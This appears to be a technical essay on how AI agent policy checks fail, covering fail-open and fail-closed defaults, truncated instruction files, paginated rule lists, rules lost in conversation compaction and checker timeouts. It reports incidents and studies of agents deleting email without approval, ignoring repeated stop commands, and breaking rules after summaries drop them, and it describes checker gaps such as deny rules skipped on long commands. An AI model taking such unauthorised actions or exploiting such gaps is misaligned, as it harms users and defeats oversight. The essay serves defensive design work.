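Cloudflare Access, which controls logins to companies' applications, has always had the opposite default. It fails closed by design, Hartman and Desai (2025) explain in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, so when the storage system behind it failed, every identity-based login through Access failed too, for almost two and a half hours. They blamed an unnamed cloud provider, though the trouble began about seven minutes after Google's. Their remedies kept Access failing closed and concentrated on more reliable storage, which Robinson and Trautmann describe in *Redesigning Workers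 KV for increased availability and faster performance*. If both defaults are harmful, a company can spend money on a check that breaks less often.

### Between open and closed

Falling back on the last rules that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", is a good way to handle a damaged rules file. It keeps enforcement going, although the old rules may lack a recent prohibition. It doesn't help if the checker itself crashes.

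Sometimes an operator can switch off only the broken part of a check. During the June outage, Cloudflare did this with Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots. Visitors still had to pass the test to get a token, but for a while they could use the same token more than once.

A read-only mode blocks actions that change something and allows the rest. Ghasi's *Failure Modes* describes such a mode for a small text-messaging project. When the rate limiter's database goes down, requests to send messages or log in fail, while requests to read messages or statistics go through without a limit. An agent could likewise keep reading mail and drafting replies without sending any. Reading still carries some risk for an agent, since even a web search sends the search terms to an outside company.

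Asking a person helps little if people rarely refuse. Suppose they refused forbidden emails only as often as Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command (13.6%), with q at 1 in 10,000 and 50 cents of someone's time per question. Asking would cost about $4.82 per email, compared with $5 for letting everything through and $2 for blocking. People would have to refuse at least 70% of the violations for asking to beat blocking. A prompt that explains that the automatic check is down might get more careful answers, but a long outage would produce many prompts.

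Different defaults for different actions follow directly from the cost formula. With some invented figures, the break-even points are far apart:

| Action | Loss from a violation (L) | Cost of a wrongful block (B) | Fail closed if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a colleague's calendar | $20 | $1 | 1 in 21 |
| Email a document outside the company | $50,000 | $2 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Delete a customer database | $5 million | $50 | About 1 in 100,000 |

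A company can decide without precise figures that the calendar lookup can fail open and the deletion probably shouldn't. But it needs a checker that can report the type of pending action to the executor, or an executor that can identify the type itself while the checker is down.

The formula leaves out one drawback of failing closed, which is that people tend to switch off a control that often blocks them wrongly. In an exercise from iximiuz Labs' *Kubelings*, a Kubernetes training course, a fail-closed check has lost the program behind it and rejects every change to the cluster. The suggested solutions are to make the check fail open or to delete it. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether those workarounds had become permanent. Cloudflare's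 own engineers had faced the same pressure during an outage in June, when they started work on relaxing network rules that depended on a user's identity or device just over an hour after the outage began.

If the mail check goes down for nine hours and fails open, emails go unchecked for that time. If it fails closed, and a frustrated administrator disables it and forgets to turn it back on for a week, they go unchecked about 19 times as long. To guard against this, Portal's installer requires at least two running copies of the checker whenever it is set to fail closed.

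## Text cut at a size limit and lists read only in part

A checker that has read only half of the rules, or half of an email, still returns "allow" or "deny" instead of an error, so the system's fail-open or fail-closed setting has no effect.

The usual cause is truncation. A program accepts a limited number of characters, list items or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When the input is longer, the program keeps the beginning, drops the rest and reports success. The next program receives well-formed text that ends early. Suppose a company's instructions to its agents are 40,000 characters long, and the rule against emailing outside the company starts at character 35,000. If the software stops reading at character 32,000, the model receives long, sensible instructions without the email rule.

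Size limits are reasonable, since long text costs money on every call to a model and fills the context window. But a program can enforce a limit by refusing the input instead of cutting it. OpenAI's Codex does this with messages that a user types or pastes, though it treats instruction files differently. Traut explains in *Enforce user input length cap* that pasting many megabytes of text could make Codex hang or crash, so Codex now blocks messages of more than about a million characters, and the user finds out at once.

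### Instruction files

Codex reads a project's standing instructions from files named AGENTS.md and adds them to the first turn of a session. By default it includes at most 32,768 bytes (about 32,768 characters of plain English), according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex drops anything beyond the limit without a warning, a log entry or any sign on the screen. *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a bug report about the same behaviour in a test version of Codex, and *Catastrophic Remembering* (Vaughan, 2026) still described the cut as silent in August. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a metric for whether Codex shortened its list of skills, but no such metric for AGENTS.md.

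The sources disagree about what the limit applies to. OpenAI says it applies to each AGENTS.md file that Codex reads. Vaughan says Codex joins the files in order, from the project's top folder to the most deeply nested one, and cuts the combined text. Suppose the top folder has a file of 20,000 bytes, a team's folder has one of 10,000 and the payments folder inside it has one of 8,000. Each file is under the limit, but together they hold 38,000 bytes. If Vaughan is right, Codex keeps about 2,800 bytes of the payments file and drops the other 5,200. A colleague who adds a page to the top-level file can then push more of the payments rules past the limit, even if the payments team has changed nothing.

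The rule *XP-007* from agent-sh, part of a tool that inspects agents' configuration files, flags any AGENTS.md over 32,768 bytes. But a tool that measures one file at a time would still pass all three files in the example. A company can also raise the limit, to 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) according to Vaughan, which helps until the files outgrow it.

GitHub's Copilot code review, which comments on proposed code changes, used to read only the first 4,000 characters of an instruction file, or roughly 600 words. GitHub (2026) removed that limit in June. The announcement describes the change as added flexibility and mentions no warning to users whose files had been too long. For those users, previously ignored rules began to apply. GitHub now advises keeping each file under about 1,000 lines and says that Copilot is more likely to process shorter files fully. This is harder to test than a fixed limit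 because a rule on line 1,400 might apply in one review and not in the next.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, warns the model when it cuts instruction files to fit a size limit. OpenClaw's *Configuration* gives default limits of 20,000 characters for each file and 60,000 for all of them together. After a cut, OpenClaw always adds a notice to the model's instructions that some files are incomplete and that the model should read them directly. The notice doesn't name the files. Their names appear only in logs and status reports, so the person who wrote the rules has to check there to find out which files were cut.

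An update can also cut rules that used to fit. In March 2026 OpenClaw had a total limit of 150,000 characters, and users could switch the warning off. A company with six instruction files of 15,000 characters each was well within that limit. Under the current default, OpenClaw drops 30,000 of those 90,000 characters, even though nobody has edited a file.

Claude Code has tighter limits for some text. In March 2026 Anthropic capped MCP tool descriptions and MCP server instructions at 2 KB each, because automatically generated descriptions were filling the context window. Anthropic does not mention any warning for cut text in the changelog entry. If the maker of a mail tool ends a long description with "do not use for outside recipients", that instruction may be cut before it reaches the model. Claude Code handles long output from hooks more carefully. It saves anything over 10,000 characters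 to a file and gives the model the file's location and a 2,000-character preview, so the model can still read the full text by opening the file.

### Checkers that read only the beginning

Even when the rules are complete, a checker can miss a violation if it reads only the beginning of an action. This can easily happen with email, because a forwarded thread usually has the oldest messages at the bottom, and a client's confidential terms may be among them.

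AWS WAF is a web application firewall, which inspects web requests before they reach a program. It can protect Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a service that connects agents to tools. By default, AWS WAF inspects the first 16 KB of the body of a request to that gateway, and customers can raise this limit to 64 KB. For some other services the limit is fixed at 8 KB. AWS's *Body* explains that the service receiving the request passes only the part within the limit to the firewall. But AWS states that if the firewall allows the request, the whole request goes through, including the part the firewall never received. For several services, AWS charges extra to inspect bodies larger than 16 KB, which gives customers a reason to leave the limit low.

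AWS WAF has an "oversize handling" setting for each rule that inspects the body. AWS uses the example of a 9,000-byte body and a limit of 8,192 bytes. The three options work as follows:

| Setting | Rule that blocks forbidden content | Rule that allows approved content |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Checks the first 8,192 bytes and ignores the last 808 | Checks the first 8,192 bytes and ignores the last 808 |
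| Match | Blocks the request | Allows the request |
| No match | Does not block it; other rules decide | Does not allow it; other rules decide |

Customers who use AWS's web console must choose an option. If they configure the firewall another way, such as with a script, the default is Continue, which lets forbidden content through if it is in the last 808 bytes. The sender gets no notice, though the firewall's logs can record that a request was too large. AWS recommends Match for rules that block, and No match for rules that allow when the firewall blocks everything else. If a customer chose Match for every rule because it sounds strict, the allow rules would approve every oversized request without inspecting it.

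Blocking every oversized request can also block legitimate ones. AWS warns that one of its ready-made size rules may do this and suggests adding a rule to explicitly allow legitimate requests. The firewall still can't inspect the part of these requests that exceeds its size limit.

Guardrail classifiers have a similar built-in limit. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that screens text for attacks on language models, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 words. Meta recommends splitting longer text into pieces and checking each one. If a developer lets the software cut the text at 512 tokens instead, the classifier scores only the opening paragraphs, and nothing in the score shows that the rest was skipped. Splitting makes false alarms more likely, because each piece is another chance for an error. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors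 are independent, a harmless document of 20 pieces will set off a false alarm about 18% of the time.

VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Claude Code once stopped applying deny rules directly beyond a fixed number of parts in one command, and that Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

People can also approve something after seeing only part of it. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked tool calls that a user can review and approve. Anthropic reports that since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has refused to let the user approve a call from that list if they can't read all of it, even if the only problem is that the terminal window is too short. A checker could likewise return "no verdict" for any action it has not read to the end, which would trigger the fail-closed settings.

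### Lists that arrive in pages

Services often deliver a long list in pages to keep each reply small. A program that loads a company's rules might ask for the first 100, then the next 100, and so on. Each page normally shows whether more remain. An MCP server includes a field called `nextCursor`, which the program sends back to get the next page, and a reply without that field is the last one. Many AWS services use a similar token or a field called `IsTruncated`. Some AWS services can return fewer items than the program asked for while more remain, so a short page does not reliably mean the list has ended.

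If the program ignores the signs that more pages remain, it stops after page one. The mistake can stay hidden for years. Suppose each page holds 100 rules. While the company has 80 rules, the program loads them all and passes every test. When an administrator adds the 101st rule, it appears in the console and the program reports that it has loaded the rules, but the new rule never applies.

Requesting a larger page may not return the whole list. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes tests of public research APIs, which programs use to query scientific and other databases. The researchers asked 14 of them for more records per page than they allow. Six rejected the request, two returned the larger page, and six returned fewer records than requested, with a success status and no error. These results don't show how common this behaviour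 is among services that deliver policies, but a developer who requests 1,000 rules at once to avoid paging could receive only 100, with a success status.

A program that reads every page can still miss a rule if the list changes between reads. Suppose there are 250 rules in pages of 100, and the service finds each page by counting positions from the top.

1. The program reads page one and gets rules 1 to 100.
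2. An administrator deletes rule 40. Every later rule moves up one place, so old rule 101 is now in position 100.
3. The program asks for page two, positions 101 to 200, and gets old rules 102 to 201.
4. The program asks for page three and gets old rules 202 to 250.

Old rule 101 is missing from the program's list. Comparing totals doesn't reveal the gap, because the program and the service both hold 249 rules. The program's total still includes rule 40, which has been deleted from the service. If old rule 101 was the mail rule, it isn't enforced until the program next reads the whole list. That may be an hour later if the program refreshes its rules hourly, or weeks later if it loads them only at startup.

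Adding a rule causes a slightly different error. If the administrator puts a new rule at the top after the program has read page one, old rule 100 moves to position 101, so the program reads it twice and misses the new rule. The totals agree again, at 251, but the program can detect this error by checking for duplicates.

The service can avoid the deletion problem by letting programs ask for "the 100 rules after rule 100" instead of "positions 101 to 200". A program will still miss a rule that someone inserts earlier in the list. A version number for the whole list solves both problems if the program starts again whenever the number changes between pages.

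### Missing deny rules and missing allow rules

Suppose the 250 entries are firms that the agent must not email, and the program reads only the first 100. The agent can now email the other 150, its messages arrive normally, and nobody complains. If the entries are instead the only firms the agent may email, the same bug cuts it off from 150 business partners, and staff will probably report the problem the same morning. An incomplete denylist is harder to notice than an incomplete allowlist because it permits too much instead of blocking too much. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 argument for granting access by explicit permission rests on the same difference.

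A list can function as a denylist without being called one. If a company lets its agent email everyone at a partner firm except three people who also work for a competitor, the list of exceptions is a denylist, and losing a name from it allows the agent to email that person. A list of employees subject to stricter rules works the same way.

A missing group list in Microsoft Entra, a service that manages logins for companies, can wrongly block a user or wrongly let one through. When a user signs in to an application, Entra can include the user's groups in a token, a signed record that the application reads. If the user belongs to more than 200 groups (150 in the older SAML format), Entra replaces the whole list with a pointer to where the application can look it up. An application that ignores the pointer will treat the user as a member of no groups. If one of its rules gives the finance group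 access to payroll, a finance employee with too many groups is locked out and calls support. If another rule bars the contractors group from sending email outside the company, a contractor with too many groups can send it, and no one reports a problem.

When software can't keep every rule, its designers can make it fail in a way that people will notice. Cloud sessions of Claude Code sometimes move from one worker to another. According to Anthropic, since 6 November 2026 Claude Code has also dropped a session's "allow" rules if it can't keep all of the session's "deny" and "ask" rules in the move. The user may then have to approve actions that used to run automatically. A person is therefore more likely to see an action that a lost deny rule would have stopped, though the rule itself isn't restored.

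### Telling the model that a result is incomplete

OpenClaw's notice about shortened files works only if the model acts on it. The same is true of the warning Anthropic added to Claude Code's cloud sessions on 4 November 2026, which informs the model that a search for connectors covers only part of the directory. Experiments in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* suggest that such warnings often have little effect.

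The researchers built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the server made a silent error, such as ignoring a condition or never reporting more than five matches, and repeated it however often the agent asked. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs.

When the software warned the models that a count had failed a consistency check, they still gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs. The models had registered the warnings, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They seem to have treated a number as required. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell to 18.2%, although the worst model was still wrong 59% of the time. A prompt that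 urged caution without any evidence of a fault made almost no difference, with wrong answers in 73.3% of runs.

Newer models varied just as widely. A warning cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave slightly more wrong answers with the warning (63.2%) than without it (59.0%). OpenClaw's notice may work better than the warning did in these tests, because a model that receives the notice can open the full file, whereas querying the faulty server again only returned the same wrong number. A company that relies on such a notice should still test it with the model it uses, and retest it after changing models.

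The researchers' own system, SilentGuard, leaves the decision to the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. The harness sends extra queries and checks whether the answers add up. If N is the number of matching records, a correct API must satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 120 records are tumour samples and 90 of those passed quality control. The count of samples that passed and the count of those that did not should add up to the total, and a correct API gives 90 + 30 = 120. An API that ignores the quality-control condition gives 120 + 120 against a total of 120, and one that never reports more than five matches gives 5 + 5 against a total of 5, so both fail the check. If a count fails twice, SilentGuard removes it from the reply and accepts only a count that has passed. Across the seven open-weight models, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, with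 no loss of accuracy on tasks without a fault.

SilentGuard achieves this mostly by declining to answer. In the faulty runs, 95.8% of its answers were that the count could not be determined. In effect, it turns a silent error into a fail-closed control, but correct answers also fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. It also can't detect a fault that leaves the sums intact. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the design, the harness alone reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. When they let the harness repair bad counts by calculating them another way, it labelled 49 wrong repairs as verified on the same six kinds of fault.

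Simpler checks can work as well as SilentGuard against some faults. Of 15 real APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault, most commonly ignoring a filter whose name was slightly wrong. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine of the APIs with one filter name wrong. Without protection, the open-weight models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. SilentGuard cut this to 21.3%, and rejecting any request that used a parameter missing from the API's published list cut it to 21.0%.

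A program that loads rules could check them with SilentGuard's sum. Suppose a company has 130 mail rules and 120 others, and a service silently returns at most 100 rules per request. Separate requests for the mail rules, the other rules and all the rules would each return 100. Since the first two counts should add up to the third, the program can detect the error and not start until someone has found the missing rules.

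## Rules lost when a long conversation is summarised

Compaction replaces the older messages in a conversation with a summary. Unlike a size limit, which cuts off whatever lies beyond it, compaction has a model decide what to leave out. Afterwards, a rule from those messages reaches the agent only if the summary repeats it.

### Why summaries leave rules out

*How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), a post from Earendil, the company behind the coding agent Pi, explains why long sessions need compaction. Each time the software calls the model, it resends the whole conversation, along with the standing instructions and tool definitions. Every message and tool result makes the next request longer, until it no longer fits in the context window and the model rejects it. Agent software usually compacts the conversation before that happens, and Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default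 threshold of 90% of the window.

Suppose a user starts a session by telling an agent not to email anyone outside the company.

1. The agent obeys, then spends an hour reading files and long email threads.
2. The conversation reaches the threshold, and the software sends the older messages to a model with a request for a summary.
3. The software puts the summary in place of those messages. Many frameworks leave the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, unchanged.
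4. The user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. If the summary mentions the contract but not the rule, the agent may well send it.

None of these steps produces an error, even if the rule is gone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted conversations of about 100,000 tokens into summaries of a few hundred, about 182 times shorter on average. Anthropic's default prompt, one of those they tested, tells the model to include anything that would help it continue the task, such as the current state and next steps, but doesn't mention rules. A ban on outside email doesn't help finish the task, so the model can easily leave it out. Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, but summaries written with it still lose rules.

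### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

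Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks. She called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake". If the test inbox never filled the context window, those weeks showed only that the agent followed a rule that was still in its context.

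The screenshot is good evidence that the agent ran deletion commands and carried on after Yue told it to stop. The cause is less certain. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that there are no public session logs, full transcript or vendor post-mortem. Other instructions may have contributed. The agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue made her request, according to Tom's Hardware, and she said she might have missed one when removing "be proactive" instructions from its files. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop.

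Accounts of the damage also differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, and Windows Central both report the loss of hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete emails. The agent later apologised and saved a rule to its memory about getting approval first. The apology doesn't establish the cause, because a model's explanation of its own error can be plausible but wrong.

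### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The software used Pi's prompt to compact the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

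The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times with a different phrase, such as "Keep going", so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 separate summaries.

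When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. In one, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may partly explain this. In an example the researchers reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional email and spam. A reminder given after such a summary contradicts the task it describes.

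### Which rules suffer most

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on nine rules, including the ban on outside email. In each test, the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke it.

None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in the conversation. After the conversation was compacted (summarised) once, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Without ever being given the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. The 30% figure comes from 189 of the study's 1,323 runs, which were spread over seven conditions. In a larger test on five of the models, the rate rose by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

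The increase depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Do not email outside the company | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploy only in one approved region | 33 |
| Do not delete a production database | 14 |
| Do not read a private security key | 10 |
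| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Do not turn off audit logging | 0 |

Violations of the first five rules, which are specific to an organisation, rose by 50 points on average, compared with 6 points for the other four, which are common safety norms. Models often refuse to break those norms because of their training, so losing the written rule matters less. But a model can't learn from general training that a particular company allows deployments in only one region. A company that tests its agent by asking it to delete the production database could easily conclude, wrongly, that compaction is harmless.

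Violations depended on whether the rule survived the summary. For five of the seven agents, Chen had another model judge whether it had. The agents never broke the rule when it survived (0 of 90 runs), but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing. Those totals include tests with planted text meant to make the loss more likely. The rates were almost the same in 81 runs with ordinary compaction, scored by three judges, at 0% with the rule and 40% without it.

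A rule's location in the context made a large difference. With three models and the five organisation-specific rules, violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software did not summarise. Rules in the system message are therefore safe only if the software leaves that message unchanged.

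### Swapping the summariser and the agent

The same model usually writes the summary and then continues the task. A high violation rate could therefore mean that it writes poor summaries or that it behaves badly after reading one. Chen separated the two by having each of three models continue from summaries written by each of the others, as well as from its own. The table shows how often the agents broke the five organisation-specific rules:

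| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's violation rate was 7% when it worked from its own summaries but 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Claude's rate fell from 47% with its own summaries to 7% with GLM's. GLM's low rate with its own summaries therefore came mainly from the summaries. A company that chooses a careful model as its agent and a cheaper one to write the summaries could lose most of the careful model's benefit.

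Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which slightly overstates the result. Averaged across the table, changing the summariser moves the violation rate by about 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moves it by about 26. Each cell also contains only 15 runs, so a single run changes that cell's rate by about 7 points.

Another test with GLM showed that the length of the conversation was not the cause. GLM never broke the rule in a 5,900-token conversation that had not been summarised and still contained the rule. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the researcher gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when the researcher added the rule back to the same summary.

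### Comparing the 30% and the 17%

Wang and colleagues also ran a much larger test on 15 instructions, ranging from "draft emails but don't send them" to "use metric units". They added each instruction to the first user message of conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction.

That 17% is a survival rate, so it isn't directly comparable with Chen's 30%, which is a violation rate. The closest match in *Governance Decay* is the 81 ordinary runs, in which 18 rules (22%) survived. The inbox experiment gives 25%, so the three survival rates roughly agree.

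The summaries lost rules for different reasons in each study, though. Chen used short conversations and set very tight limits on summary length. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% with a 300-word limit to 23% with a 15-word limit. Wang and colleagues allowed longer summaries, but their conversations were far longer too. In one of their settings, about 90% of instructions survived when conversations were 10,000 tokens long, and the rate fell as the conversations grew.

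The results averaged 17% but ranged from 0% to 98%. A method that kept only the last five turns lost practically every instruction, as did one that deleted less important words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt kept 98% of instructions in long research sessions but only 6.7% in chat histories, which the researchers had built by joining many separate conversations. A good result on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on another.

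The two studies disagree most about what happens before compaction. In Chen's short conversations, the agents always followed a rule they could still read. Wang and colleagues tested compliance with a question that had one compliant and one non-compliant answer. When gpt-oss-120b had the full conversation, including the instruction, it chose the compliant answer 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% without the instruction. The instruction had lost much of its effect because it was so far back. Compliance rose above 93% when the researchers instead placed the instruction after a summary, so a summary with the rule beside it can work better than a complete history with the rule near the beginning.

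Artificially inserted instructions might be easier to lose than real ones, so the researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in software problem reports. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. But the model chose the compliant answer at least 80% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers put the constraint back. Many of these constraints probably require what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

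### Rules that are weakened or misapplied

A rule can also stop working while some of its words remain. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, distinguishes three ways that a rule can fail on its way to the model:

- **The rule disappears.** "Do not delete release files unless the verification succeeds" is no longer anywhere in the context.
- **The rule becomes weaker.** The summary keeps something like "clean up files when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade.
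- **The rule attaches to the wrong object.** The summary keeps "do not delete anything in this repository", but the agent has moved on and "this repository" now means a different one.

A keyword search could miss the second and third failures because the context still contains text that looks like the rule. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the evidence for rules attaching to the wrong object is the weakest of the three.

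Santos-Grueiro tested how easily rules are lost or weakened by replaying the recorded sizes of real agent sessions while varying how full the context was. The sessions came from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and OpenHands, a coding agent. Rules in a protected position, such as the system message, always survived. One AutoGen method lost rules in ordinary history in 85% of cases, even when other material filled only half the available space. OpenHands kept such rules until the space was full, then dropped or weakened all of them, depending on the method. None of the original sessions had come close to filling the space, so the replay shows that rules can be lost or weakened but not how often this happens.

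A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In a test of 90 runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro found no attempts at a forbidden action, although the rule was missing or altered in 20 of the runs. If the models had broken missing rules as often as in *Governance Decay* (38%), the chance of seeing no violations in 20 independent runs would be less than 1 in 10,000. Differences in test design are a more likely explanation than luck. The final request in *Governance Decay* was for something the rule prohibited, while Santos-Grueiro used neutral requests. Santos-Grueiro's tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy, which could have helped the models avoid the forbidden action.

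Summaries can also include approvals that the conversation doesn't support. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found these false approvals in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These figures may be too low, because the AI judges read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, and a later set of 48 runs showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11. False approvals seem to be much rarer than missing rules, but a checker that searches the conversation for the user's consent could accept one as genuine.

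### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chat histories. The share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, another open-weight model, but most rules were still lost.

With constraint pinning, the software stores the rules separately, adds them back word for word after every compaction and checks that they are present. In Chen's main tests, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens per compaction. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation. Pinning still worked when the relevant rule was pinned alongside 15 others. However,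 a message impersonating the operator could still get some agents to break a pinned rule.

Pinned rules take up space too, so a long enough list will run into the size limits that also affect instruction files. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases designed to strain the available space. In 25 of them, the agent continued with some relevant rules missing when the software didn't check that they all fitted. With the check, the software stopped in those cases, so pinning needs its own fail-closed setting.

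It also needs a person or program to identify the rules. That is easy for a company policy but harder for an instruction like Yue's, which a user types in the middle of a conversation. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software then attached to the summary. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions remained after compaction, and compliance reached 93% to 96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most about 13 seconds.

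This method, constraint extraction, has gaps where a company would most want it to work. Rules about actions, such as not sending email, had the lowest survival rate of the five types tested, at 88% on average and 83% in chats. The extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool. It also leaves out any instruction that isn't clearly meant to last. As the researchers describe it, the extractor adds instructions but never removes them. If a user later approves the deletions, the instruction to wait will still be on the list, and the agent has to work out which instruction applies.

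Users can get some of the benefit of pinning by putting lasting rules in a file that the software reloads. VelvetShark, who helps maintain OpenClaw, advises this because OpenClaw's instruction and memory files survive compaction, while instructions typed in chat do not. Chen's result for rules from memory is consistent with this, because the rule there was part of the history that the software summarised. Reloading can be unreliable too. *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, a small test by rulestack, found that the main instruction file came back after all eight compactions, but the text of a skill was missing after two of them. Eight trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a company should test each place where it keeps rules.

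### Moving a rule into code

All these remedies put the rule back in the model's context, but the model can still break it. In the inbox experiment, 13 sessions ended in deletions even after the user had repeated the rule. The delete tool carried out every call it received. If it had been built to delete nothing until the software had recorded the user's approval, the agent couldn't have deleted those emails, whatever the summary contained.

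Many agent programs state such rules only in the prompt. Santos-Grueiro recommends also checking each proposed action in code, against a copy of the policy stored outside the conversation. The policy has to specify who may do what, to which object, under what conditions and with what evidence. A rule like "Do not send anything that might alarm the client" is harder to express in this form than "Do not email outside the company", so it still depends on being in the model's context.

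Code also can't easily enforce a rule that a user makes up during a session, because nobody has programmed it. A company can instead require approval for a whole class of actions, such as every deletion or every outside email. That would cover an instruction like Yue's without the software having to interpret it, but it brings back the approval prompts that people tend to accept almost automatically.

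## Checks that run out of time or start too late

A checker that has every rule and reads the whole action can still return its verdict too late. Most executors wait only a limited time for the verdict, because otherwise a stuck checker would freeze the agent. If no verdict arrives in that time, the executor follows its default, which in a fail-open system is to run the action. A "deny" that arrives a second later can't undo an action such as sending an email.

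Suppose a company's agents make ten million tool calls a day and 0.1% of the checks miss their deadline. Then 10,000 actions a day go unchecked. If one call in a thousand breaks a rule, about ten forbidden actions get through daily. An agent that makes 200 tool calls in a single session has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of taking at least one unchecked action.

### Why missed deadlines cluster

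Those calculations spread the misses evenly, but a busy checker misses far more deadlines than a quiet one. In a simple model from queueing theory, checks arrive at random, take varying amounts of time, and go through one checker in order. If the checker can handle c checks per second and a checks arrive per second, the share that take longer than t seconds is

e^(−(c − a)t)

For a checker that can handle ten checks a second, with a deadline of two seconds, the model gives:

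| Checks arriving per second | Share that miss the deadline |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% |
| 8 | 1.8% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 9.5 | 37% |

Increasing the load by 12.5%, from eight checks a second to nine, multiplies the misses by about seven. A daily average miss rate of 0.1% could therefore come from roughly ten minutes in which one check in seven is missed, with almost none missed the rest of the day.

Agents also create their own bursts, because a model can request several tool calls at once. If five calls arrive together, each with a ten-second deadline that starts on arrival, and the software checks them one at a time at four seconds each, only the first two checks finish in time. Claude Code avoids part of this problem by running matching hooks in parallel. At most 12 hooks that use a model can run at once, but a waiting hook's timeout starts only when the hook does.

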